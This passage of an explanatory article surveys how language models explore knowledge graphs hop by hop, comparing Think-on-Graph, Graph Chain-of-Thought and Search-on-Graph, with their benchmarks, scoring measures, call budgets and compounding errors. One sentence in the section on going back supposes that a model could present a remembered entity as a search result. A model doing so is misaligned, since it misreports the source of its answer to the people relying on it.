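# Language models that explore knowledge graphs step by step, and whether this improves their reasoning

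## Knowledge graphs, multi-hop questions and two ways to retrieve

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as a network. Each node stands for an entity, such as a city, a film or a person, and each edge stands for a named relation from one entity to another. *Knowledge Graphs* (2020), an introduction to the field, defines one as data "intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world". Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Canberra, capital of, Australia). The object of one triple can be the subject of another, so a program can start at one entity and reach others by following a path of edges.

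Since about 2023, researchers have let language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, explore knowledge graphs step by step. Given a question, the model looks at the edges around an entity named in the question, picks some of them, reads what they lead to, and continues until it can answer. The older, simpler method is to fetch one batch of facts and have the model answer from that.

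### Freebase and Wikidata

Nearly all the material for this research comes from two public graphs. One is Freebase, which the company Metaweb opened in 2007. Google later bought Metaweb and closed the site in 2016, but researchers still use copies of the data. *Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) reports that Freebase has 45 million entities and 3 billion facts, and uses it for its own test questions because people had curated it. The final version dates from 9 August 2015, according to *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (Yih, Richardson and colleagues, 2016), so any test based on Freebase covers the world as it was then.

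Wikidata, which the Wikimedia Foundation hosts and volunteers edit, opened in 2012 and is still growing. It held more than 123 million entries in October 2026. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper by and for Wikipedia's volunteers, reports that about a third of Wikidata's items have always been records of scholarly articles, and that these are now in a separate graph from the main one. Researchers query both Freebase and Wikidata in SPARQL, the standard query language for databases of triples.

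### One question, edge by edge

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its method with a question about the majority party in the country where Canberra lies. Canberra is the topic entity, an entity named in the question from which a search can start. The search follows an edge labelled "capital of" from Canberra to Australia, and each edge it follows counts as one hop. Australia is a bridge entity, which the question doesn't name but the search must pass through. A second hop, along "prime minister", leads to Anthony Albanese. (That triple cannot come from Freebase, whose last version is almost seven years older than Albanese's government.) The facts that a system retrieves for one question form a subgraph, here two triples, and the language model that writes the answer from them is the reader.

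The graph in this example has no "majority party" relation, and the two hops never reach a party. The reader gets the correct answer by supplying a fact from its training, that Albanese belongs to the Labor Party, and treating the prime minister's party as the majority party. That assumption is usually right in a parliamentary system but would be wrong under a minority government.

Sun and colleagues tested their system with ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and checked where its correct answers came from on three sets of test questions. About 7% of the correct answers combined the retrieved paths with the model's own knowledge, and roughly 20% relied on the model's own knowledge alone. A correct answer therefore does not by itself show that the search found anything.

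### Bridge questions and comparison questions

A multi-hop question requires two or more connected facts, which may or may not have to be found in order. The vocabulary for this distinction comes from work on text. In *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write 112,779 questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. Their example of a bridge question asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, which requires first identifying that person as Thom Yorke. Their example of a comparison question asks whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Both names are in the question, so the two look-ups can happen at the same time.

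Samadi and Rafiei (2023), in *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions*, write the difference down as probabilities. Let *q* be the question and *c₁* and *c₂* the two documents that it takes to answer it. The chance of retrieving both is

- for a bridge question, P(*c₁* | *q*) × P(*c₂* | *q*, *c₁*);
- for a comparison question, P(*c₁* | *q*) × P(*c₂* | *q*).

They read 1/P as the number of documents a retriever can expect to fetch before it has the right one. As an invented example, suppose the chance of reaching Thom Yorke's page is 1 in 200 from the words of the Radiohead question alone, and 1 in 2 once the retriever has seen his name. A system that never looks at its first result has to fetch about 200 pages to be reasonably sure of including his, while one that does look needs about two. For the basketball question, the second factor does not contain *c₁*, so looking at the first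 result does not reduce the number of pages to fetch.

Many real questions don't fit neatly into the bridge or comparison type. Samadi and Rafiei applied a rough test to the HotpotQA training questions, based on whether the question and documents share rare words. About 20% came out as pure bridge questions and 14% as pure comparison questions. Another 63% were mixed, meaning the question shares enough rare words with both documents that a retriever might find them in either order, or together. These percentages depend on how rare a word must be to count. Some questions that seem to need two steps can also be answered in one. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports a manual check of 100 HotpotQA bridge questions, of which 27 required multi-hop reasoning. Another 35 had a one-hop solution only because the wrong paragraphs supplied with them were easy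 to rule out, mostly by the type of entity they described, so these questions might still be hard in a search over all of Wikipedia.

A graph, unlike plain text, also lets a retriever find the facts it needs without first identifying the bridge entity. It can collect every triple within two edges of Canberra, which will include the facts about Australia's government even though Australia isn't in the question. But the number of triples grows quickly with each hop. If each entity had 100 edges, two hops would take in about 10,000 triples and three hops about a million, so the system needs a way to pick out the few that matter.

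### Four ways to use the graph, and what sets exploration apart

The simplest option is to let the model answer from memory, without using the graph. This fails when the relevant fact is newer than the model's training data or too obscure for the model to have retained.

A second option is to translate the question into one formal query and run it. *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021), a survey, describes this as one of the two mainstream approaches of its time, alongside retrieving relevant facts from the graph. It reports that translation systems struggle to cover the variety of complex questions, and that every extra relation or entity in a question increases the number of candidate queries. A query also has to match the graph's relations, so a query for Australia's "majority party" returns nothing if the graph lacks that relation.

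In one-shot retrieval, a program selects a subgraph in a single pass and gives it to the language model that answers the question. *Simple Is Effective* (2024) presents one such system, SubgraphRAG, whose language model has had no further training for the task.

The fourth option is exploration, in which the model picks some edges, sees where they lead, and picks again. The main distinction Sun and colleagues make is between exploration and all other ways of using a graph. They argue that in the older approach, the model only translates the question into a database query and takes no part in the search.

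The number of hops does not separate exploration from one-shot retrieval. A single SPARQL query can cross four edges, and a one-shot retriever can return facts three edges away. What separates them is whether later choices depend on earlier observations. In one-shot retrieval the subgraph *S* is a function of the question and the graph *G*, settled before the reader starts:

*S* = f(*q*, *G*), then answer = reader(*q*, *S*).

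In exploration each choice *aₜ* is a function of the question and of everything observed so far, and the next observation *oₜ* is whatever the graph returns for that choice:

*aₜ* = π(*q*, *o₁*, …, *oₜ₋₁*), then *oₜ* = G(*aₜ*).

Here the policy π is the language model together with its instructions. A loop that fetches all neighbours and then all their neighbours, regardless of what it has found, takes several steps but is not exploration in this sense.

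Many systems fall between these two approaches. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems that answer multi-hop questions into four patterns: retrieving first and then reading, interleaving retrieval with reasoning, writing a plan and then carrying it out, and searching through many candidate lines of reasoning. Several of the systems it compares fit two patterns.

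*The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) trains a model to split a question into simpler ones before any search. One example asks which city is the birthplace of the author of "Without End" and also hosted Euro 2012. The first sub-question returns two authors, Ken Follett and Adam Zagajewski. The system inserts each name into a second sub-question about birthplaces and gets Cardiff and Lviv. A third returns the host cities, and only Lviv is in both sets. The plan is fixed, so the system cannot change course if the first search returns something unexpected, but the text of the second search depends on the result of the first.

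Samadi and Rafiei describe a retriever that is harder to place. It appends each document it finds to a numerical representation of the question, then searches again with the result. Ji and colleagues classify it as retrieving first and reading afterwards, because it searches a small, fixed number of times and the reader then works in a single pass. But each search depends on what the previous ones found, which puts it closer to exploration, except that no language model makes the choices. Think-on-Graph is also a mixture, because if it reaches its depth limit without enough facts, it discards the search and answers from what the language model learned in training.

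Models that explore a graph may or may not have been trained specifically to do so. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, sort the field by whether a system relies on prompting, added information, training or agents. A system that explores using only prompts and tools, such as Think-on-Graph, is a training-free agent.

### The standard benchmarks

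Three sets of test questions dominate this research, and all three rest on Freebase.

WebQSP is the oldest. Yih and colleagues took 5,810 questions from an earlier collection and asked five annotators who knew Freebase to write a SPARQL query for each. The annotators succeeded for 4,737 questions, of which 1,639 were set aside for testing. In the annotation interface, they picked a topic entity, then the relation that leads from it to the answer, then any extra conditions. For "who voiced meg on family guy?" the topic entity is Meg Griffin. The path runs from her to an unnamed node that represents one television appearance, and from there to the actor, on the conditions that the series is Family Guy and the kind of performance is voice. This path has two hops, though most people would call it one fact. Freebase uses such unnamed nodes for events with several participants, so a hop count on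 Freebase can overstate how much reasoning a question requires. Yih and colleagues call many WebQSP questions simple.

ComplexWebQuestions, or CWQ, grew out of WebQSP. Talmor and Berant took its queries, extended them automatically, and had crowd workers turn the results into natural English, which gave 34,689 questions. The method of extension determines what each question demands:

- In 45% of the questions, the compositions, they replaced an entity's name with a description of it. "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" is one of these. Deleting the name creates a bridge entity by design.
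- Another 45%, the conjunctions, add a second condition, as in "What films star Taylor Lautner and have costume designs by Nina Proctor?" Both people appear by name, so a system can fetch two lists of films at once and compare them.
- The remaining 10% ask for an extreme or set a numerical limit, such as the school with the latest founding date among those that Ernest Rutherford attended. Here the schools must come first and their dates after.

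So a little over half of the questions in CWQ, the benchmark that claims for exploration rely on most, require look-ups in a particular order. Talmor and Berant acknowledge that automatic generation makes the mix of questions artificial.

GrailQA is the largest of the three, with 64,331 questions. Gu and colleagues generated query templates at random from Freebase's relations and filled in entities. A graduate student then checked the queries and kept those that a real user might plausibly ask, about 86.5% of them. Students wrote a question for each remaining query, and crowd workers rephrased it. GrailQA was designed to test whether a trained system can handle combinations of relations, or whole subject areas, that were absent from its training questions. It is less suited to studying multi-hop search than its size suggests, because 44,340 of the questions (69%) involve a single relation.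 Of the rest, 16,610 involve two, 3,254 involve three, and only 127 involve four.

Long chains are also rare in the other two datasets, WebQSP and CWQ. Sun and colleagues counted the relations in the reference queries and found that few had more than three. Their method also gained little from searching beyond a depth of three.

*Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (2025) introduces GTSQA, a newer question set based on Wikidata. Its questions come from a curated extract of a 2015 copy of Wikidata. The extract has 2.5 million nodes and 535 relation types. Each question comes with the exact subgraph that leads to its answer. GTSQA leaves out any question whose subgraph contains a fact that is no longer in the current Wikidata, a check that is not possible for tests on Freebase.

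### How to score an answer

Several measures recur. Hits@1 is the share of questions for which the first answer given is correct. Hits is the share for which at least one of the answers given is correct. F1 evaluates the whole set of answers by combining precision, the share of given answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the system gave: F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

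Take the question of which countries border Mexico. There are three: the United States, Guatemala and Belize.

| Answers given, in order | Hits@1 | Hits | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Guatemala, Belize | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Guatemala, Honduras | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Honduras, Guatemala | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| All 195 countries, in alphabetical order | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

Hits favors long lists of answers, and Hits@1 counts only the first answer. A system with a high score on one measure may do poorly on another. Yih and colleagues scored the same answers from one system at 71.7% by average F1 and 63.9% by the share of questions for which it returned exactly the right set. The names of measures also vary, and Sun and colleagues use "exact match accuracy" and Hits@1 for the same thing. Scores from two papers are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way.

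The fourth measure, triple recall, evaluates only the retriever and is the share of the triples needed for the answer that it found. Suppose an annotator decided that the Canberra question needs three triples: Canberra to Australia, Australia to Albanese, and Albanese to the Labor Party. The search in the example found the first two, so its triple recall is 2/3, but the answer still scores 1 on Hits@1 because the model supplied the third from memory. Triple recall does not penalize irrelevant triples, so a retriever that returned the entire graph would score 1.

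### Three questions in one

Whether exploration improves reasoning is really three questions, and a study that settles one of them may leave the others open.

One question is whether a model that explores a graph answers better than the same model with no graph. This is easy to test, but the test mostly measures how much the facts help. If the answer was missing from the model's training data or has changed since, almost any method that fetches the right triple will help, and stepwise search gets credit for a gain that a single fetch might also have produced.

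It is harder to test whether exploration beats one-shot retrieval, because both methods must use the same graph, questions and answering model, and differ only in how they choose facts. Talmor and Berant ran a similar test on web search in 2018. With the same search engine and answering model, splitting the question into parts raised the share of correct first answers from 20.8% to 27.5%. Their answering model was weak by today's standards and they searched web pages, so this gain is a poor guide to what a modern model would gain on a knowledge graph. Even if exploration clearly won, the result would not show whether the model reasoned better or just had better facts. Measuring triple recall helps separate the two.

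Think-on-Graph may call its language model up to 22 times to answer one question with its default settings, which search three hops deep and keep three paths at each step. A reader given a ready-made subgraph needs only one call. The extra calls take time and money that could instead go toward a larger subgraph or a stronger reader, so even a real gain of a few points in Hits@1 may not be worth them.

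## How a language model walks a knowledge graph

Think-on-Graph divides the work between a program and a language model, so it may need 22 model calls for one question. The program runs the search and queries the graph. At fixed points it stops, gives the model a list of options, and continues with the ones the model picks. Sun and colleagues released the method in 2023 and published it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024. They call this kind of exploration LLM⊗KG and the older methods LLM⊕KG.

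*StructGPT* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), an early example, gave a model one function that lists the relations around an entity and another that fetches the triples for chosen relations. After each hop, the model judged whether to stop. Other researchers have since reversed the roles, so that the model runs the search by calling functions one after another and the program only carries out each call.

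### One round of Think-on-Graph

The search begins when the model names the topic entities in the question, up to *N* of them. *N* is the beam width, the number of partial paths that the search keeps at any time, and Sun and colleagues set it to 3. Each round then makes every path one edge longer:

1. The program lists the relations that lead into or out of the entity at the end of each path. On Freebase, two ready-made SPARQL queries do this, one for each direction.
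2. The model picks the relations that help most with the question and scores them between 0 and 1, so that the scores add up to 1.
3. The program fetches the entities at the other end of each chosen relation.
4. The model scores those entities in the same way, and the program keeps the *N* best paths.
5. The model reads the paths as a list of triples and replies yes or no to whether they are enough to answer the question.

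If the reply is yes, the model writes the answer. Otherwise, another round begins, up to a depth limit *D*, which is also 3.

Steps 2 and 4 prune the options. Pruning relations before entities keeps the lists short. For example, Australia is linked to thousands of people and places through far fewer kinds of relation, so a model that picks "prime minister" doesn't have to look through the country's rivers and towns.

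The model doesn't write queries and doesn't need to be given the names of the graph's relations in advance. To move to another graph, a developer only has to replace the prewritten queries. For Wikidata, Sun and colleagues used nine ready-made calls to a web service.

### Canberra in two rounds

The question about the majority party in Canberra's country has one topic entity, Canberra, so the first round starts there. The program lists all of Canberra's relations, and the model keeps "capital of", "country" and "territory". The first two lead to Australia, and "territory" leads to the Australian Capital Territory. Each relation leads to only one entity, so there is nothing to prune and each entity gets a score of 1. The search now has three paths of one edge each, but none of the three triples includes a party or a government, so the search continues.

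In the second round, the program lists the relations connected to Australia and the Australian Capital Territory. The model keeps "prime minister", which leads to Anthony Albanese, and rates this as enough information to answer the question.

That decision depends on the wording of the check. Sun and colleagues ask the model whether it can answer with the triples *and* its own knowledge. If they asked about the triples alone, the correct reply would be no, but here the model replies yes because it can supply Albanese's party from memory. A model without that memory should reply no and start a third round from Albanese, where the graph may have an edge to his party.

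Pruning also relies on the model's memory. One worked example, from CWQ, asks who influenced Arthur Miller and was himself influenced by Lucian. The correct answer is William Shakespeare, and after two rounds the best path (with a score of 0.75) runs from Miller to Shakespeare to Lucian. To find this path, the model had to keep Shakespeare in the first round, when its prompt contained the question, the relation "influenced by" and a list of the people who influenced Miller. The prompt didn't show which of them Lucian had influenced, so the model had to rely on memory or guess.

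The other two paths in the beam contributed nothing. One (score 0.2) goes from Lucian to Socrates to Parmenides. The other (score 0.05) goes from Miller to an unnamed node about his education and back to Miller.

### Why the ceiling is 22 calls

Each pruning call covers one path. The program puts all the relations around an entity into a single prompt, and later does the same with all the entities that one relation leads to. With *N* paths, a round therefore takes *N* calls to prune relations, *N* calls to prune entities and one call to check the evidence. After *D* rounds, one more call writes the answer:

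*D* × (2*N* + 1) + 1 = 2*ND* + *D* + 1.

With *N* = 3 and *D* = 3, that is 18 + 3 + 1 = 22.

This formula leaves out the call that finds the topic entities. It also includes calls for a full beam in the first round, but a question with one topic entity has only one list of relations to prune in that round, so its search can use at most 20 of the 22 calls.

Most searches stop well before the maximum number of calls. Sun and colleagues measured an average of 14.3 calls per question on CWQ, 11.2 on WebQSP, 10.4 on GrailQA and 8.7 on SimpleQuestions, where a single edge answers each question. A search that stops after one round needs at most eight calls (three, three, one and one), so some searches on SimpleQuestions must have run for two or more rounds.

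Sun and colleagues also describe cheaper versions, and the formula shows where each one saves:

| Version | Most calls | With *N* = 3, *D* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | 2*ND* + *D* + 1 | 22 |
| Relation-only variant | *ND* + *D* + 1 | 13 |
| Think-on-Graph, with one prompt for all paths in each pruning step | 3*D* + 1 | 10 |
| Relation-only variant, with one prompt for all paths | 2*D* + 1 | 7 |
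| Think-on-Graph, with a small text-matching program that does all the pruning | *D* + 1 | 4 |

The text-matching program saves the most but lowers accuracy, because it only compares the wording of a relation or entity with the wording of the question.

### Following relations and ignoring entities

The relation-only variant, ToG-R, drops one of the two pruning steps. The model still chooses relations, and the program still fetches the entities they lead to. But if the model replies that the evidence is not enough, the program picks *N* of those entities at random and starts the next round from them. This removes *N* calls from every round and lowers the maximum number of calls to 13.

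Sun and colleagues justify the random choice by assuming that entities sharing a relation to the same starting point are probably of the same kind, and so have similar relations of their own. For example, all the people who influenced Arthur Miller are likely to have an "influenced by" relation. So the next list of relations will look much the same whichever entity the program picks.

The assumption is reasonable for relations but not for answers. Everyone on the list may have an "influenced by" relation, but the question needs a person whose relation leads to Lucian. If the graph names twelve influences on Miller and the program picks three at random, it will keep Shakespeare one time in four. Random picking can lose only entities in the middle of a path, because the model sees all the entities found in the latest round before the program discards any. If the answer is already among them,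 a bad pick does no harm.

ToG-R also leaves out the names of the intermediate entities. Its evidence consists of the topic entity, a chain of relations and the entities at the end. One example asks in which state Sampson Salter Blowers went to college. The evidence links Blowers to Harvard College through two relations about education, and the model adds from memory that Harvard is in Massachusetts. This works for a single chain, but when a question depends on a particular entity in the middle, the model has no name to check. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason the full method scored higher on most of their question sets.

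Leaving out the names can also help. Some Freebase nodes, such as the one for Miller's education, have no name, and a model can't sensibly score a node from a blank label alone. ToG-R avoids this problem by not asking the model to judge entities in the middle of a path.

### What happens at the depth limit

If the model still replies "no" after the third round, it answers from memory, with no triples in the prompt, and nothing in the answer shows that the search failed. For a question with three topic entities, this can take all 22 calls, though a single call without the graph would probably have given the same answer.

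For the questions that Think-on-Graph answered correctly, Sun and colleagues compared the relations on the explored paths with those in the reference query. On average, the two sets were identical for 30% of these questions and had nothing in common for 21%. They take the 21% as a sign that the search finds new routes to the answer, and sometimes it does. For a question about the spring training stadium of the Philadelphia Phillies, the reference path has three relations, and the search reached the same stadium in two. But some answers came from memory alone, and these can be correct whatever path the search took, so some of the 21% are probably failed searches followed by a correct guess.

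### Functions that the model can call

In *Graph Chain-of-Thought*, Jin, Xie and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed schedule with four functions that the model can call in any order. They built the system for graphs whose nodes carry text, such as a research paper with its title and abstract. To test it, they wrote 1,740 questions about ten graphs from academic publishing, online shopping, books, healthcare and law.

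| Function | What it returns | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| RetrieveNode | the node whose text best matches a phrase | finding a paper from its title |
| NodeFeature | one attribute of a node | the year a paper appeared |
| NeighborCheck | a node's neighbors of one kind | the paper's authors |
| NodeDegree | the number of neighbors of one kind | how many authors it has |

Each turn has three parts. The model first writes down what it still needs to know, then writes a function call, and the program runs the call and adds the result to the conversation. Jin and colleagues put three worked examples into the prompt to show the model how this goes. One of them asks where a paper about the discs around young stars appeared:

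- In the first turn, the model calls RetrieveNode with the paper's title and gets an identification number.
- In the second, it calls NeighborCheck for the venues linked to that number and gets two more numbers.
- In the third, it calls NodeFeature twice to turn the numbers into names.
- In the fourth, it ends the search with a call to Finish, which contains the names of two journals.

The prompt also includes a description of the graph so that the model can make valid requests. This is easy for the academic graphs, which have three kinds of node, and still practical for the healthcare graph, which has 11 kinds of node and 24 kinds of edge. Freebase has thousands of kinds of relation, so a system for Freebase has to show the model which relations are available as it searches.

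NodeDegree returns a count, so the model doesn't have to read and count a long list. To find how many papers cite a famous article, the model needs only that number, whereas Think-on-Graph would have to fetch the citing papers and prune them to three.

A model that writes its own function calls can also make errors that Think-on-Graph largely rules out, such as asking for something that makes no sense. When a program lists the options, the model can still choose badly, but only among options that exist. Jin and colleagues show two failures by GPT-4. In one, it made the wrong call because it matched a word in the question and ignored the word's meaning. In the other, it misunderstood how the graph's nodes are connected. Without the worked examples, the weaker GPT-3.5 scored close to zero on every graph, even though the prompt described the graph and all four functions.

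### A single search function

*Search-on-Graph* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published at the data mining conference KDD in 2026) reduced the tools to one function, Search. (This Sun is not the Sun of Think-on-Graph.) Search takes an entity, a direction (incoming or outgoing) and, optionally, a list of relations to look for. It returns a table of the entity's neighbors in that direction, with the number of rows at the top.

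The function cannot find an entity by name, and in the tests it didn't have to, because the question sets come with the topic entities already marked. According to Sun, Yu and colleagues, the tests of Think-on-Graph also used these marks, which may be why its formula has no term for finding topic entities. Both systems therefore started every search in the right place, which a system that takes questions from the public couldn't count on.

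Their main example asks for the capital of the country where Vincent van Gogh was born. The model searches outgoing edges from van Gogh and gets a table with his profession, art forms, date of birth and place of birth, Zundert. It searches from Zundert and finds that the Netherlands contains it. It searches from the Netherlands and gets only a list of relation names, because the country has too many neighbors to show. It picks "capital" from the list, searches again with that relation, and gets Amsterdam. The path has three hops, and the model takes four searches and a fifth turn to answer. If the graph had an edge straight from van Gogh to the Netherlands, the model would see it in the first table and could skip Zundert.

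The rule that applied to the Netherlands has two thresholds. If an entity has more than 50 neighbors in the chosen direction and the model has not named any relations, Search lists each relation's name once and leaves out the neighbors. If the model has named relations and the results exceed 1,000 rows, Search returns the first 1,000.

Sun, Yu and colleagues tested this rule on 200 one-hop questions with Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model with downloadable weights. They compared it with two simpler ways of returning results:

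| Format of the results | Tokens per question | Turns per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON, the database's own format | 12,047 | 3.06 | 76.5% |
| Compact table | 7,982 | 3.05 | 74.5% |
| Compact table, with relation names only for large entities | 5,623 | 3.93 | 78.0% |

The rule adds almost one turn per question, but together with the compact table it cuts the text by more than half. The accuracy gain is less certain, because 3.5 percentage points on 200 questions is seven answers.

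The rule works better for entities with many kinds of relation than for relations with many values. A search for everyone born in the Netherlands would match far more than 1,000 rows even with the relation named, and Search would cut off the list, possibly losing the answer. A model can sometimes avoid this by starting from a different entity, if the question names one.

Long lists also take more turns. The model is instructed to examine every entity that a relevant relation returns, even if there are hundreds. In one of the prompt's worked examples, the question is which structure in Charlotte, North Carolina, dates from 5 June 2007. The first search returns four tourist attractions. The model searches from the Bechtler Museum, which has no date, then from the Billy Graham Library, which opened on that day, and then from Bojangles' Coliseum, which opened in 1955. It then answers without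 checking the fourth, the Carolinas Aviation Museum, so the example breaks the instruction to examine every entity. With one search per candidate, the walk gets longer in proportion to the list. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026), which trains models to use the same function, shortens the walk by having the model query several entities in one call.

Qwen3-30B needed much less guidance than GPT-3.5 did. With only a description of the function, it did far better than without the graph. Adding one worked example brought another clear gain, but using more than three added little. The graphs and questions differ from those of Jin and colleagues, so the comparison is rough, but the result fits the general improvement in models' use of tools.

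### Who decides which edges survive

In all three systems the model chooses the edges, but Think-on-Graph keeps at most three paths per round. It therefore has to drop at least one relation when four look useful, and weak candidates may fill the remaining places when only one does, as with the path from Arthur Miller back to himself. A tool-calling agent has no such limit and can follow a single relation or check ten candidates in turn.

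Sun, Yu and colleagues argue that beam search "exponentially expands the search space" and gives the model too many irrelevant facts. The first claim is wrong for a beam of fixed width. Think-on-Graph keeps at most three paths at the end of each round, and its calls to the model increase in proportion to the depth. The second claim is stronger, because the final prompt contains all the surviving paths, including the bad ones.

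Some recent agents use a ranking program to filter edges before the model sees them. In *Autonomous Knowledge Graph Exploration with Adaptive Breadth-Depth Retrieval* (2026), the model requests a node's neighbors, can restrict them to certain kinds, and can have the program rank them against a short search phrase that the model writes. *CARA* (2026) describes a similar tool that always keeps only the top-ranked neighbors. Ranking shortens long lists more selectively than a cut after 1,000 rows, but a fact whose wording doesn't match the search phrase may never reach the model. In *Delegate or Pay* (2026), a second model chooses which relation to follow.

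### What the model reads

Think-on-Graph divides the search into many short, separate prompts. The prompt for pruning relations contains the question, the name of one entity and that entity's relations. The prompt for pruning entities contains the question, one relation and a list of entity names. Only the prompts for the sufficiency check and the final answer include the paths, so the model chooses its next edge without seeing how the search got there, what is on the other paths, or what it just rejected. In the notation for exploration above, each choice can depend on every earlier observation. Pruning in Think-on-Graph depends on the question and the current list, and earlier results affect it only by determining that list.

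A tool-calling agent usually reads the whole conversation at every turn, including the rows it didn't use. That gives it more to reason with, but the text grows with each call, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how much the model reads. Search-on-Graph takes five turns to answer the van Gogh question, while Think-on-Graph could make up to 20 calls for a three-hop question with one topic entity. But each Search-on-Graph turn includes everything that came before it, while most of Think-on-Graph's calls are short.

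Developers have tried to limit the length of the conversation. The agent in *Delegate or Pay* keeps the question and each earlier call with the shape of its result, but drops the reasoning text of earlier turns. *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026) compares an ordinary tool-calling agent with a model that works in a Python session. The session stores results in variables, so the model can filter and combine them without reading every row. The model can also make many graph calls in a single step.

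### Whether the model can go back

Think-on-Graph can't return to an edge that it has pruned, because each round extends only the surviving paths. It guards against wrong turns by keeping several paths in its beam, so a bad choice on one path does no lasting harm if another is right. This protection is weaker when the paths overlap, as they did in the first round from Canberra, where two of the three ended in Australia.

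A model in a tool-calling loop needs no special mechanism to go back, because it can search again from any entity it has already seen. Sun, Yu and colleagues suggest that the model try the other direction if the first shows nothing relevant. A model with a function like RetrieveNode can also move to a different part of the graph. *CARA* and the adaptive breadth-depth system both provide a search over the whole graph partly for this purpose.

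That freedom could let a model jump to an entity it remembers from training and present it as something the search found. The interfaces in *Wikidata Search Traces* prevent this by rejecting any call with an identifier that appeared in neither the question nor an earlier result. The agent can still go back to entities it has already visited or seen.

Plan-on-Graph, a 2024 system, searches a graph hop by hop and can revise a path that turns out to be wrong. It first splits the question into smaller goals. According to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), it then keeps a record of the facts it has explored, the paths it has found and the status of each goal, and checks after every hop whether it has enough evidence. The search takes many planning calls. When the same study adapted Plan-on-Graph to graphs built from text, it counted 22.1 for each retrieval. *PPoGA* (2026) extends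 this self-correction to the plan, which the system can rewrite when the goals turn out to be the problem.

### Who decides to stop

In all these systems the model decides, within some limit, when it has enough evidence to answer. Think-on-Graph asks the model after every round whether the evidence is sufficient and accepts only yes or no. A tool-calling agent stops by answering instead of making another call. It is not asked whether its evidence is sufficient, so if it becomes confident too early, it can answer without considering this. But it can stop between any two calls, while Think-on-Graph has to finish a round first.

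Tool-calling agents have much looser limits than three rounds. Jin and colleagues tell the model that it may take as many steps as it needs. *GraphWalk* (2026) allows 30 iterations, and *Wikidata Search Traces* gives its tool-calling agents up to 100 model calls and, for pay-per-use models, 50 cents per question. Researchers therefore can't derive a useful ceiling like 22 from the design alone. They have to measure the length of a walk, which depends on the question, the graph and the model's judgment.

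The agents also handle an unfinished search differently from Think-on-Graph, which discards the partial results. In Search-on-Graph, a model that can't find enough may fall back on its own knowledge, but everything it has found stays in the conversation. *Delegate or Pay* sets budgets for calls and time, and when one runs out, the agent gets a final turn in which it can only give an answer, with its partial results still in view.

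## What theory says about the number of steps needed

An agent that follows edges one at a time reads much less of a graph than a program that collects every entity within a set number of hops, but it can pick a wrong edge. Suppose every entity has 50 edges and the answer lies three hops from the topic entity. The full neighborhood has up to 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 entities at the third hop. An agent that always picks the right edge reads three lists of 50, or 150 edges. But if it picks the right edge 90% of the time at each hop, it reaches the answer only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time, whereas the full neighborhood always contains the answer.

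### How errors add up over a walk

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound…*, write the same calculation as (1 − ε)^(*K* + 1), where ε is the chance of an error at each step and *K* is the number of bridge entities. A three-hop chain has two bridge entities, so the exponent is 3. Small differences in accuracy per hop matter more as the chain gets longer:

| Chance of the right choice at each hop | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
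|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 96% |

Even if each step succeeds 99% of the time, a run of 69 steps is more likely to fail than succeed, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The paper treats the formula only as a baseline because it assumes that steps are independent and that no error can be undone. An agent that notices a wrong turn and goes back will do better than the formula predicts, while one whose errors lead to more errors may do worse. When GPT-4 edited code in an agent called SWE-agent, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit.

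Keeping several paths makes the search more likely to succeed while still reading only a tiny part of the neighborhood. If the right edge is among the best three 98% of the time at each hop, a beam of three paths succeeds 0.98³ ≈ 94% of the time over three hops. It reads 50 edges at the first hop and 150 at each of the next two, or 350 in all.

Another protection is to ask the model several times at each step and take the most common reply. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that the number of samples needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length, if the right choice is more likely than any single wrong one. In the three-hop example, three votes per hop raise the accuracy of each choice from 90% to 97.2%, and the accuracy of the whole walk from 73% to 92%. The proof assumes that the samples are independent. A model that misunderstands a relation's name will probably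 misunderstand it in all three votes, in which case voting adds model calls without improving accuracy.

With the full neighborhood, the risk is that the reader fails to find the answer among 125,000 candidates. Wan and colleagues tried to set an upper limit on a reader's accuracy in one pass. If all possible answers are about equally likely, the limit is (*C* + 1)/β, where *C* is the amount of information the model's output can carry and β is how uncertain the answer remains given the question and the supplied text. With *C* = 200 bits and β = 400 bits, the limit is about 50%.

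The theorem is hard to apply to real questions. If the supplied text settles the answer, then strictly no uncertainty remains, so β is zero and there is no ceiling. Wan and colleagues instead assume that β rises with the length of the text and exponentially with the number of hops, and their prediction of a sharp fall in accuracy depends on that assumption. They found curves close to the prediction for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small models from 2025, and both models did better when a program split the question into one-hop parts. These results are evidence about small models and do not prove a limit on models in general.

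### Look-ups in one batch or in several rounds

Computer scientists study a simpler version of this problem, called pointer chasing. There are *k* tables with *m* entries each. The first entry of the first table gives the position to read in the second table, the entry there gives the position to read in the third, and so on. A program that reads one entry per round needs *k* rounds. A program with fewer rounds must read some entries before it knows whether they matter.

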